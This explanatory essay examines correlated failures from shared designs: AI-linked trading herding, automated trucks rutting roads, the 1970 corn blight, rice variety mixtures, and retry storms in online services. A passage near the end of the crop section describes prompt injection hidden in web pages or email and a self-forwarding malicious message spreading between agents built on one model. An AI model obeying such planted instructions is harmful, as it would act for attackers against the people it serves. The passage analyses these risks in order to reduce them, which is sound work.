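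AI service outages offer a natural test because they remove a shared model while the market keeps running. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that individual investors disagreed more about the same share during ChatGPT outages. A measure of coordination across shares was 0.141 during outages and 0.208 in comparison periods. These investors were people consulting a chatbot, so the result suggests that a shared model can align traders even when they make the final decisions themselves. But an outage also removes a source of information, so losing a common view may not explain the whole change.

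The effect was different for automated trading on two blockchains. *AIDA* (2026) matched a register of 5,868 AI outages with records of trades. On the Base blockchain, traders created an estimated 24% fewer new trading programs while OpenAI's services were down, though the true drop could be close to zero. Programs already in use kept trading as usual on both chains, so their owners seem to use AI to write the programs rather than to make each trade. Programs written with the same model could still share a bug that the model introduced.

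Trading records can easily mislead anyone looking for crowds of AI agents. *Herding or Racing?* (2026) found that when accounts on decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges did move together, it was in large part because they were racing to react to prices on a centralised exchange. Projects that advertise AI trading may also not do any. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten prominent projects and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. Even when trades were public, the researchers couldn't verify whether software or a person had started them.

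### What regulators are watching

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across major economies, warned about model monoculture in 2024, according to Hansen and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expressed concern about market concentration in 2025. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, cited by Ross and her colleagues, adds that institutions with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. Michael Clements, a director at the US Government Accountability Office, told Fortune that many AI models learn from the same data and that having only a few major providers could lead to herding.

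In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) suggest that AI advice could instead lead to fewer price bubbles, because agents in the information-cascade experiment described earlier copied other traders less than people did. They also found that telling agents to maximise profit made them follow the crowd more when that was the best choice. Agents that rely on their own information can still crowd into one trade if that information comes from the same documents.

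In 2007, rival firms with separate programs held similar positions. Counting AI providers would not have revealed this crowding, so a regulator would need to compare positions and borrowing across firms, including firms that use different models. Ross and her colleagues recommend testing how closely groups of models act together, as well as how well each performs alone. These tests could detect similar decisions before traders build up large positions, but they would not show how much money depends on those decisions or how quickly lenders could force a sale.

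## Truck wheel paths and road wear

The hedge funds of August 2007 strained the market by selling within the same few days. Trucks can strain a road even when they use it at different times, because each one adds slightly to the damage left by earlier trucks. Human drivers vary their position in the lane, which spreads the damage out. An automated truck can keep to one line within a few centimetres, so a fleet of them could concentrate its weight on two narrow strips, which engineers call channelised loading.

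### How asphalt ruts and cracks

A typical main road has a layer of asphalt over a base of crushed stone, which rests on soil. When a wheel passes, the asphalt bends slightly and its underside stretches. After enough passes, small cracks form there and grow upwards, which is known as fatigue cracking. The wheel also presses the layers down, and because they don't spring back completely, the small dents add up to a rut.

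Engineers often estimate fatigue with Miner's rule. If a spot can take N passes of a given load before it cracks, each pass uses up 1/N of its life:

damage = number of passes / N.

The spot fails when its total damage reaches 1. In a widely used design formula, damage per pass grows with roughly the fourth power of the stretch, so a spot that stretches half as much takes about a fifteenth of the damage. A wheel that passes slightly to one side can therefore do much less damage to the spot.

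Lateral wander is the side-to-side spread of wheel positions within a lane. For human drivers, it depends on vehicle type, personal habits, wind and trailer alignment, according to *A Simple Model to Estimate the Increase in Pavement Life* (2025). Researchers compare three patterns, or wander modes. With zero wander, every truck takes the same line. Human-like wander follows a bell curve, with most trucks near the middle and fewer towards the edges. With uniform wander, trucks are spread evenly across the available lane width.

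### The same trucks on one track or several

Suppose a lane has room for five parallel wheel tracks. Each can take 10 million passes before it cracks, and a million trucks use the lane every year. The table shows how long the first track takes to crack. The last column assumes that each pass also does half as much damage to the tracks on either side, because a tyre stretches the asphalt next to it.

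| How the trucks spread out | Passes on the busiest track | Life, no effect on neighbours | Life, with effect on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one track | 100% | 10 years | 10 years |
| Human-like: 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 40% | 25 years | 17 years |
| Evenly over three tracks | 33% | 30 years | 15 years |
| Evenly over five tracks | 20% | 50 years | 25 years |

With human-like wander, for example, the middle track takes 400,000 passes a year. The two tracks beside it take another 400,000 between them, and each of those passes does half as much damage to the middle track as a direct pass. The total is equivalent to 600,000 direct passes a year, so the middle track lasts about 17 years.

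The road lasts longest when trucks spread evenly over five tracks. But once the effect on neighbouring tracks is included, the road wears out slightly sooner under trucks spread evenly over only three tracks than under human drivers who use all five. Road life therefore depends on both the width available to the trucks and how evenly they use it.

### What the simulations predict

Engineers in Texas measured how closely one automated vehicle kept to its line on a straight mile of road at 20 mph. The standard deviation of its side-to-side position was between 3 and 7.5 cm, while the figure usually assumed for human drivers is 25 cm. The engineers then simulated a road in Austin designed for 30 million standard axle loads over 20 years. They compared human-driven trucks with automated trucks of the same number and weight, and used the largest deviation they had measured, 7.5 cm, for the automated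 trucks.

With automated trucks, cracks covered half of the wheel path after 178 months, compared with 228 months for human drivers, so the narrower wander cut the road's fatigue life by 22%. Ruts were 30% deeper and reached 7.5 mm after 96 months instead of 157. When the engineers gave the automated trucks uniform wander over about a metre, fatigue life rose to 265 months and ruts took 194 months to reach 7.5 mm, both longer than with human drivers.

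A narrow rut also holds deeper water than a wide one of the same depth, because the slope of the road drains less of it. The engineers estimated the water depth as

rut depth − (half the width of the rut × slope).

Automated trucks wear ruts 60 cm wide, compared with 90 cm for human drivers, and the narrower ruts hold deeper water. On a road with a 1.5% slope, the water in a 7.5 mm deep rut is 3 mm deep if the rut is 60 cm wide and 0.75 mm deep if it is 90 cm wide. The deeper water would lower the calculated speed at which tyres lose contact with the road from 64 mph to 48 mph.

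Yeganeh, Vandoren and Pirdavani (2024), in *Automated Trucks' Impact on Pavement Fatigue Damage*, simulated zero and uniform wander with different lane widths and different shares of automated trucks. These are their damage figures under Miner's rule for a road with 10 cm of asphalt after 30 million passes:

| Traffic | 3 m lane | 3.5 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven | 7.61 | 6.70 |
| All automated, uniform wander | 12.02 | 6.23 |
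| All automated, zero wander | 25.38 | 25.38 |

Zero wander increased the damage by 233% in the narrow lane and 279% in the wide one, compared with human drivers in the same lane. Uniform wander increased it by 58% in the narrow lane but reduced it by 7% in the wide one. All the damage figures are far above 1, so this road would crack long before it had carried 30 million passes. Yeganeh and colleagues advise readers to rely on the trends rather than the exact size of the changes.

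Uniform wander fails in the narrow lane because a truck 2.59 m wide has only 41 cm of room to move. The comparison also favours human drivers because it lets their trucks cross the lane markings, while the automated trucks always stay inside. The human-driven trucks' positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 cm, which, if centred in the lane, would put about 39% of them partly over the markings.

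In the wide lane, replacing a fifth of the human-driven trucks with zero-wander automated trucks, which all took the same line, raised the damage by 48%, from 6.70 to 9.94. Replacing the same share with automated trucks that had uniform wander lowered it by about 1%.

A stronger road can offset channelised loading. Doubling the stiffness of the crushed-stone base cut the damage from zero-wander trucks by about 77%, to roughly 5.9. That is less than the damage human-driven trucks did to the original road.

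Yeganeh and colleagues compare their results with an earlier simulation by Chen and colleagues (2019). In the earlier simulation's worst case, where every truck had zero wander, fatigue damage was 2.7 times that caused by human-driven trucks. *A Simple Model to Estimate the Increase in Pavement Life* gives an increase of 146%, or about 2.5 times the damage, for what appears to be the same simulation. Yeganeh and colleagues' own figure for the wide lane is 3.8 times.

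*Finite Element Modeling of Different Autonomous Truck Combinations* (2026) reports that uniform wander reduced rutting by 36% and fatigue damage by 28% on average. The baseline appears to be zero wander, so these figures can't show whether automated trucks would damage roads less than human-driven ones. The abstract applies both figures to all the truck and tyre combinations, but the conclusions give the 36% for one type of truck and attribute the 28% to a change of tyres. In the paper's model, uniform wander did the least damage, followed by human-like wander and then zero wander.

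### Evidence from real surfaces

All of these results come from models rather than measurements of wear under an automated fleet. The most direct physical test used a machine in Virginia that rolls a loaded truck wheel along a short strip of road. Engineers kept the asphalt at 40°C and ran the wheel at 4 mph. When they confined its path to a spread of 10 cm, ruts were 57% deeper than with a human-like spread under the same total load. This result supports the direction of the models' predictions, but the test used one slow wheel on one type of road.

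Driverless trucks have also worn out a real road. In 1996, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) began running them around WesTrack, a 2.9 km test track in Nevada, to compare types of asphalt. Four trucks, each pulling three trailers, drove at 65 km/h, following wires buried in the road. In two and a half years, they put more than ten years' worth of motorway-level traffic on the track, according to FHWA's *At WesTrack, It's a Wrap* (1999).

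The trucks' paths varied by less than 2 mm from one pass to the next. Ashmore and Mitchell write in *WesTrack* that without added wander, the tyres would have pressed their tread pattern into the asphalt. The operators therefore programmed the trucks to drive up to 38 cm from the wire. For automated highways, Ashmore and Mitchell recommend wander that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of at least 10 cm, and suggest giving each truck a different wander program.

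The trucks also followed errors in their shared guide, a buried wire. Paving machines had knocked it slightly out of line, so every truck steered left and right at the same places on every lap until the operators laid a new, straight wire.

WesTrack can't show how much damage wander prevents, because it didn't compare wander modes. All the test sections developed some ruts, but FHWA's *Performance Testing for Quality Roads* attributes them to summer heat, the choice of stone and heavy loads. The designers had also built the sections to fail within two years.

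Mines now use driverless trucks every day, often on dirt roads that rut easily. *Optimizing Autonomous Haulage*, an article in the mining magazine *E&MJ*, warns that these trucks follow exactly the same route each time and don't steer around the ruts and potholes that a human driver would avoid. Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* that researchers still disagree about how wide haul roads should be and how to deal with channelised loads.

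The patent *Anti-rut system for autonomous-vehicle guidance* proposes a guidance system that varies each mine vehicle's path within a corridor of safe positions. The inventors considered letting vehicles drift freely inside the corridor, but rejected this because the first groove would pull later wheels into it and deepen. In one version, the guidance system makes each vehicle follow random paths generated by a computer. The abstract gives the preferred version, which repeats a set of carefully chosen paths on a fixed schedule.

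### One program, two results

In the Texas simulation, one way of programming the trucks shortened the road's fatigue life by 22% compared with human drivers, and another lengthened it by 16%. In each case, every automated truck followed the same rule. This is good evidence that a common rule can be an advantage, since trucks can follow the same rule without taking the same position. It also suggests that variety in software would not be enough to spread the wear. If ten manufacturers each wrote their own program to keep trucks of the same width in the centre of the lane, the trucks would still wear the same two strips.

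The results for the narrow lane show, however, that the rule has to suit the road. Truck manufacturers, who write the steering programs, also need a reason to adopt the rule, since the road's owner usually pays for repairs. The owner may therefore have to require or reward wander.

Spreading load is easier on a road than at an overloaded server. Under Miner's rule, only the total number of passes over each spot matters. If all the trucks moved together to a new random position each day, their choices would be perfectly correlated on any one day, but the road would still wear evenly over the years. When agents all send their jobs to one server, they lose some of them immediately, and choosing a different server the next day doesn't recover them.

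Yeganeh and colleagues distinguish individual wander, in which each truck varies its own position, from cooperative wander, in which connected trucks hold different positions in a coordinated group. Individual wander is enough to spread trucks evenly over time, so they don't need to know each other's positions. If 30 million passing trucks each pick one of 30 positions at random, every position receives about a million passes, typically to within 0.1%. Random choice spreads load much less evenly when there are few choices, as when nine agents each choose once between two servers.

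Timing still has some effect on roads. *Finite Element Modeling of Different Autonomous Truck Combinations* estimates that asphalt needs about two to five seconds to recover most of its shape after a load. When trucks drive a few metres apart at 90 km/h, each one passes less than a second after the one ahead, before the asphalt has recovered. In Fahad and Nagy's simulations, described in *A Simple Model to Estimate the Increase in Pavement Life*, gaps of less than 3 m caused extreme damage when the trucks had zero wander.

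Roads also wear slowly enough for their owners to respond. An inspector can measure ruts as they form and ask for a new steering program years before the road fails, while a server can be overloaded within a second. But changing the program doesn't repair the road, whereas a server can often recover once the excess requests stop.

A truck can drive 20 cm to one side with almost no disadvantage, as long as it stays safely in its lane. But an agent that agrees to a later appointment or a slower server may leave its user worse off, so a rule that spreads agents out can inconvenience people more than one that spreads trucks out.

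## Disease in uniform crops

Automated trucks strain a road by all doing the same thing, but the plants in a uniform crop can fail together because one disease can attack them all. The best-known case is southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop in 1970.

### Seed without tassels

By the end of the 1930s, farmers in the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the United States, planted only hybrid corn. Seed companies make hybrids by crossing two inbred lines. Each corn plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on its ears, so it can pollinate itself. Companies planted the two lines side by side, and workers pulled the tassels off one line by hand so that the other would pollinate it.

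A trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm, made this work unnecessary because plants with it produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the material around a cell's nucleus. It contains the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which a corn plant inherits from its mother. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* traces the trait to plants that P. C. Mangelsdorf found at a Texas research station in the mid-1930s. Seed companies preferred it to other types of sterility because plants with it stayed sterile in hot weather, according to Shike in *When the Corn Died*. They used it widely from the early 1960s, and Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 contained it.

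Breeders could cross T cytoplasm into many different inbred lines. The resulting hybrids differed in their nuclear genes, which make up almost all of a plant's genes, but had the same mitochondrial genes. One of these, T-urf13, made the plants both sterile and vulnerable.

*The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize* (1999) explains that sterility occurs because a layer of cells that feeds the developing pollen breaks down early. The protein that the gene produces makes the plants vulnerable to race T, a new strain of the blight fungus. When race T's toxin binds to this protein, the protein opens pores in the inner membrane of the mitochondria and the cell dies. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* outlines this mechanism. The hybrids' other genes varied, but this didn't protect them because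 the toxin's target was the same in every plant.

### Warnings before 1970

*Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that researchers had found the new strain in the Philippines in 1961. A different disease, yellow leaf blight, gave a clearer warning. In 1967, a seed producer in Wisconsin noticed unusual symptoms on his corn, which the plant pathologist Gayle Worf traced to another fungus. The following year, Worf saw that the disease had badly damaged the T-cytoplasm rows in seed fields but had hardly touched the other parent line.

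Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted pairs of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Only the plants with T cytoplasm were susceptible. Worf recalls in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) that he presented this result to seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggested using normal cytoplasm at vulnerable sites. The industry's chief distributor of inbred seed rebuked him in front of the meeting.

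Art Hooker, a scientist at the University of Illinois, saw symptoms of southern corn leaf blight in the autumn of 1969, but by then seed companies had harvested the seed for 1970. In the spring he wrote that the hybrids varied genetically but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform", which left most of the crop exposed.

### The summer of 1970

Bauer lists three conditions for the epidemic: a susceptible crop, a fungus able to attack it, and warm, damp weather. If any one had been missing, the disease would not have spread widely. The blight moved through Florida and other southeastern states between late February and June. Winds then carried spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

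Phil Specht, who farmed 900 acres in Iowa, told Heistad (*Crop seeds, part 1*, 1984) that a neighbour came over one Sunday that August to say the corn was dying. Some poorly drained fields yielded 10 to 15 bushels per acre, compared with a national average of about 72. Terry Williams, then a new researcher at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, had given his father a hybrid without T cytoplasm to plant on 15 acres in Indiana. Shike reports that the field stood out so much that farmers drove from all over to see it.

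Bruns puts the damage at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) gives about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. These figures are uncertain. Bauer compares the July forecast of 83.1 bushels per acre with the December estimate of 71.7, a fall of 13.7%, although he calls it 15%. The fall also includes losses from drought in some areas, so the blight alone probably caused a somewhat smaller loss.

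### Mistake or bad luck

The usual lesson drawn from the epidemic is that genetic uniformity is dangerous. It led US scientists to produce a 1972 report on the genetic vulnerability of major crops, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). Mooney, a critic of the seed industry quoted in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*, argued in 1979 that the many brand names on sale had disguised how similar the seed was. A farmer who bought from several companies to spread the risk could still have planted T cytoplasm in every field.

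Balint-Kurti and Pataky dispute the textbook story that breeders blundered because they didn't understand uniformity. They describe the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful advance in seed production, stress that it lasted only one year, and credit publicly funded research with ending it. Pataky himself had given the usual lesson in an interview with Shike forty years after the epidemic.

Bad luck only partly explains the epidemic. The gene behind a convenient trait happened to be the target of a toxin, and Bauer confirms that nobody knew this when breeders adopted the trait. But *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) found the toxin's genes in ancestral species of the fungus, which suggests that they are ancient. The yellow leaf blight fungus, which makes a different toxin that affects the same plants, appeared at about the same time. This suggests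 that the huge area of T-cytoplasm corn favoured any fungus that could attack it. The seed industry had also heard about Worf's experiment two seasons before the epidemic, though that was too late to replace most of the seed.

The epidemic was short partly because the companies still had lines with normal cytoplasm. They went back to removing tassels by hand and grew extra seed over the winter. For 1971 they had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half the crop, and more of it went to the states that had suffered most. Some farmers had to plant grain saved from an earlier harvest, and new hybrids reached fields without the usual long testing. By the 1972 planting season, race T was no longer a problem.

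Bauer judged that the weather helped even more in 1971. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. However, a warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 to 14 days early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July slowed the disease. In late August, about 55% of the Corn Belt's corn acreage had slight or mild infections, but less than 20% had anything worse. National yields that year were the highest on record at the time. Sumner and Littrell's field study in Georgia, *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, supports the idea that early planting helped. It found more blight lesions on corn planted in April than in March.

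This quick recovery makes 1970 hard to find in the long-run figures. *Blight is right*, a blog post about the epidemic, quotes a commenter who once showed an audience about 70 years of US corn yields without the dates and asked them to pick out the blight year, which nobody could do. With the rising trend removed, 1970 is more visible, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage.

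The yield record is good evidence that the blight was not a lasting disaster for the national food supply. It is weaker evidence about the danger of uniformity, because a national average combines ruined fields with healthy ones, and because the dip would have lasted longer if companies had had no other seed to return to. The comparison with droughts and floods also leaves out that seed with normal cytoplasm would have protected the 1970 crop from race T, whereas diversity within an industrial crop, by the post's own account, offers little protection against bad weather.

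Breeders in South Africa withdrew T cytoplasm only after an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*. Seed companies have since gone back to male-sterile corn. The most widely used type now has C cytoplasm, which resists southern corn leaf blight, as *Comparative transcriptome analysis of isonuclear-alloplasmic lines unmask key transcription factor genes* reports. But a new disease that attacked C cytoplasm could again affect many hybrids at once.

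### Two kinds of rice in one field

The best-known test of variety as a remedy for crop disease took place in Yunnan, in south-west China. Zhu Youyong and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2000 and described the test in more detail in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001). Farmers in Yunnan grow both glutinous (sticky) rice, which is very susceptible to a fungal disease called rice blast, and hybrid rice, which is much more resistant.

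In 1997, the researchers first tried planting different varieties in neighbouring small fields, but the disease was still severe in the fields of susceptible rice. Farmers at another site changed the design to one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid rice, a pattern some people in the area had used since about 1983. This worked so well that the team adopted it.

In 1998, farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships, a total of 812 hectares. The next year, they planted mixtures on 3,342 hectares in ten townships. The researchers measured the effect at 15 sites in 1998 and 30 in 1999. At each site, they divided one field into three plots, one with the mixture, one with only glutinous rice and one with only hybrid rice. In each plot, they recorded the percentage of branches in the rice heads that the disease had killed.

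In 1998, blast on the glutinous rice was 94 to 99% less severe in the mixture than where that rice grew alone, and the 1999 results were similar. Blast on the hybrid rice was 1 to 25% less severe in 1998 and 59% less severe on average in 1999. By the second year, farmers in the area did not need to spray fungicide against blast.

The experiment was unusually large and had control plots in the same fields, but it did not isolate the effect of resistant neighbours. Glutinous plants are taller than the hybrids, so their heads stood above the rest of the mixed crop. The team suggested that temperature, humidity and light at that height were less favourable to the fungus (summarised in Berkelaar, 2004). Spores also had to travel further between susceptible rows. The mixture may also have prevented any single strain of the fungus from becoming dominant.

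Much of the extra rice probably came from the added rows rather than from disease control. Farmers kept the usual spacing of the hybrid rows and planted glutinous rice between them, and the mixed fields produced about 830 to 920 kg more rice per hectare than hybrid rice alone. When Sichuan province tried the method in 2001, a drought kept blast low even in the unmixed plots, but Rice Today still reported a gain of 500 to 1,000 kg per hectare.

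### When mixtures help

Later trials found smaller effects. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* tested one of the original pairs of varieties and found that mixing reduced the incidence of blast on the glutinous rice from 22.1% to 8.9%, a fall of about 60%. The change on the hybrid was too small to rule out chance. In *Mix and manage*, a study of wheat blast, mixing reduced a combined measure of disease by 66% when a susceptible variety made up a third of the mixture and a highly resistant one the rest, but by only 35% when the susceptible variety made up two thirds.

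The varieties also have to differ in the genes that the disease exploits. Berkelaar notes that some of the combinations Zhu's team tested gave no control. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus*, studied terraces in Yunnan where farmers have grown two subspecies of rice, indica and japonica, side by side for centuries. In their tests, fungus strains from japonica plants rarely infected indica plants, which carry more of the relevant resistance genes. An indica plant can therefore block the spread of these strains between japonica plants. Japonica plants protect indica plants less well, since most strains from indica could infect both subspecies.

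In a chapter of Mew and colleagues' book, the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt explains that mixtures generally work less well when plants of the same variety grow in clumps. This may be why the field-by-field trial failed. Mixtures tend to work better over large areas than in small experimental plots, where spores blow in from neighbouring plots. In East Germany, the share of barley land planted with mixtures rose from zero in 1980 to 92% in 1990, while the severity of powdery mildew fell from 50% to 10%. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the decline.

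### When the spread stops

Suppose each infected plant would infect R others in a field where every plant is susceptible. If only a share s of the plants are susceptible, and spores land on all plants equally, then each infected plant infects

R × s

others on average. The disease dies out when this number is below one, which happens when s is less than 1/R.

Suppose R = 5 and a large field starts with 100 infected plants. A round is the time an infected plant takes to infect others.

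| Susceptible share of plants | New infections per infected plant | New infections in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 62,500 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3,906 |
| 20% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 6 |

The threshold here is 1/5, or 20%. Below it, susceptible plants still catch the disease, but each round of infection has fewer cases than the last. Resistant plants protect susceptible ones by absorbing spores that would otherwise have infected them.

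A mixture can slow a disease a great deal without reaching the threshold. If R were 50, the susceptible share would have to fall below 2% to stop the spread. At 20%, one infected plant would lead to 1,000 new infections in the third round, compared with 125,000 in a uniform field. The harvest might then come before the disease did much harm. The mixture in Yunnan may have worked this way, since about one row of rice in five was susceptible and blast became rare but did not disappear.

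The growth rate per round is the logarithm of R × s, which equals ln R + ln s. Halving the susceptible share therefore lowers the growth rate by the same amount whether the share falls from 100% to 50% or from 20% to 10%. Mundt traces this logarithmic relationship to Leonard's 1969 work, and experiments on several cereal diseases have supported it.

R also depends on the weather. If half of a well-mixed crop is susceptible, the disease spreads in a warm, wet summer when R is 5 and dies out in a cool, dry one when R is 1.5. If a region's susceptible plants are instead grouped in whole fields, the disease can still spread within each of those fields as it would in a uniform crop.

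The calculation assumes that the fungus doesn't change. A strain that could infect both varieties would make the susceptible share 100% again. Mundt reports that in limited field observations such strains have not spread rapidly in mixtures, but neither models nor experiments have settled whether they eventually will. Zhu's team screened 208 varieties for new combinations, partly to prepare for the fungus adapting.

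### Shared weakness and congestion

The corn plants failed because they all had the same weakness, not because they were competing for limited capacity as agents at an overloaded server do. A single T-cytoplasm plant in a field of resistant corn would still have been vulnerable to any spore that landed on it. Extra capacity, queues, random delays and private randomness would not have helped, because the weakness did not depend on how the plants behaved.

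The best outcome also differs between the two cases. Agents choosing between two servers need to stay split between them even when they know everything about both, whereas the seed companies' best policy, once they knew which component was at fault, was to remove it from every plant. Variety is most valuable before that point, while nobody knows which component a disease will attack next. The blight supports the view that sameness is a hazard, but it also shows that the owners of a common design can correct a fault in it.

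Unlike demand for a server, a fungus also evolves. A strain that can infect the most common variety of a crop has the most places to grow, so a widely planted variety favours the diseases that can attack it. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes a similar epidemic in oats, Victoria blight, which followed the introduction of a single gene. In both crops, breeders had introduced the gene less than 30 years before the epidemic.

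Among AI failures, the closest match is an attack developed against a widely used model. An attacker who finds wording that misleads one copy can use it on the others, so the most popular model offers the largest reward. The fraud that all five agents missed in Reid and colleagues' example fits this pattern. The agents had different jobs, but this protected them no better than different nuclear genes protected the hybrids. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, could work the same way. A website redesign that stops every copy also exposes a shared weakness, but it is a looser match because nobody is adapting the website to exploit that weakness.

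The spread threshold applies only if the failure passes from one agent to another. For example, a malicious message might instruct each agent that reads it to forward it to ten others. If only one model obeys the message, and fewer than one in ten recipients run on that model, the message will die out. But if a company uses that model for all its agents, the message could still spread through the whole company, just as blight could spread through a uniform field in a region with many varieties.

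Agents that run on different models can still share other components. Agents from rival developers might all use the same software to read web pages or store passwords, and a flaw in that software could expose all of them. Someone who checked only which models the agents used would miss the shared software, just as a farmer who looked only at the brands on the seed bags could miss that the seeds had the same cytoplasm.

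## Load on online services

Software that many agents share can also overload a service when something goes wrong, because programs often retry (resend) requests that fail. Agents reach most online services through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A program that sends these requests is called a client. A client usually has a timeout, the longest it will wait for a reply, and may retry if no reply comes in that time.

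A single retry adds little load and often works, because many faults last less than a second. Retries do harm when thousands of clients send them during the same fault.

### How a short fault becomes a long one

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests per second and its users make 600. Clients time out after two seconds and retry up to twice, so they send a failing request three times. The service then stops for ten seconds while incoming requests queue up.

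At first, 600 requests arrive per second. The first retries raise this to 1,200 after two seconds, and the second retries raise it to 1,800 after four. When the service restarts, 14,400 requests are waiting, which is more than 14 seconds of work. Another 1,800 arrive every second and the service can handle only 1,000, so the queue grows by 800 per second. Although the fault is over and the service is running at full speed, clients give up before it reaches their requests.

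The queue will shrink only if fewer than 1,000 requests arrive per second, including retries, so users have to make fewer than 333 new requests per second. Yet the service comfortably handles 600 on an ordinary day. It could recover without losing any users if it discarded every request that had waited more than two seconds.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for failures like this one. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system in a stable state recovers from a temporary overload by itself. A system in a vulnerable state can handle its normal load, but a trigger can push it into an overload that continues after the trigger has gone. Whatever keeps the overload going is called the sustaining effect. The service in the example is stable below 333 user requests per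 second and vulnerable between 333 and 1,000. The ten-second stop is the trigger, and the retries are the sustaining effect.

Operators often run systems in a vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache, a store of ready answers, answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

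The researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, including four at Amazon Web Services. Retries sustained more than half of them, though this share may be too high because the researchers treated retries as one of the signs of a metastable failure. Engineers' errors triggered about 45% of the failures and load spikes about 35%, and many had more than one trigger. In over 55% of cases, operators had to shed load directly, for example by dropping requests. Most of these outages happened between 2011 and 2021, before language-model agents were common, so ordinary software is enough to cause them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable.

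### Machines that fall into step

Clients can also start acting at the same time when nothing has failed. Floyd and Jacobson noticed this in 1988 at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and described it in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994). The routers, machines that direct network traffic, each sent the others an update every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, they were all sending their updates at the same time, although engineers usually assumed that such updates would stay spread out because each router kept its own time.

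In Floyd and Jacobson's model of how routers synchronise, a router sets its timer for the next update only after it has sent its own message and processed any that arrived in the meantime. If router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy, each has two messages to handle. They finish and set their timers at the same time, forming a cluster.

Larger clusters take longer to complete each cycle. In a simulation of 20 routers, the timer ran for about 121 seconds and each message took 0.11 seconds to handle, so a cluster of ten takes about a second longer per cycle than a router on its own. The cluster drifts later each cycle and picks up other routers as it reaches them. At that rate, it would drift through the whole two-minute cycle in roughly four hours.

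Floyd and Jacobson found that adding a single router can abruptly turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. Enough random variation in the routers' timers prevents this. At the research centre Xerox PARC, where routers took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, the timers needed at least one second of randomness.

The paper also describes two simpler causes, a shared clock and a recovering server. Traffic on some networks peaked on the hour and half-hour, and several users fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour. In the Sprite operating system, clients checked a file server every 30 seconds, and after a failure many of them became synchronised and slowed its recovery.

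AI agents could synchronise in all these ways, even if they ran on different models. It is less clear how much harm the synchronised routers did. Floyd and Jacobson found that large routing updates made some routers drop other traffic, but they had no direct evidence that synchronisation caused the drops.

### Exponential backoff with jitter

The usual remedy for retries that arrive together has two parts. Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, typically up to twice as long as before. Jitter is a random delay that stops machines from acting at the same instant. In a common version, a client that has failed n times in a row follows these steps:

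1. Work out the longest allowed wait, which is 2ⁿ seconds or 32 seconds, whichever is shorter.
2. Pick a random whole number of seconds between 1 and that limit.
3. Wait that long and try again, or give up after a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose 1,000 clients all fail at the same moment. The service recovers at once, but it can serve only 100 requests per second and rejects the rest. With jitter, the figures are averages:

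| Retry rule | Retries sent | Busiest second | Time until 97% of clients succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 5,500 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| Backoff without jitter (the longest allowed wait each time) | 5,500 | 1,000 | 222 seconds |
| Backoff with jitter | 2,350 | 600 | 14 seconds |

Without jitter, all the clients return in one wave. The service accepts 100 of them, so 900 return in the next wave, 800 in the one after that, and so on. Backoff alone lengthens the gaps between waves, and the service is idle during those gaps. With jitter, about 500 clients return in the first second and 600 in the next, and after six seconds the service can accept every request that arrives.

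Retrying every second looks fastest only because rejecting 900 requests uses none of this service's capacity. If more than 700 requests in one second made the service crash, it would never recover under either rule without jitter, but it almost certainly would with jitter.

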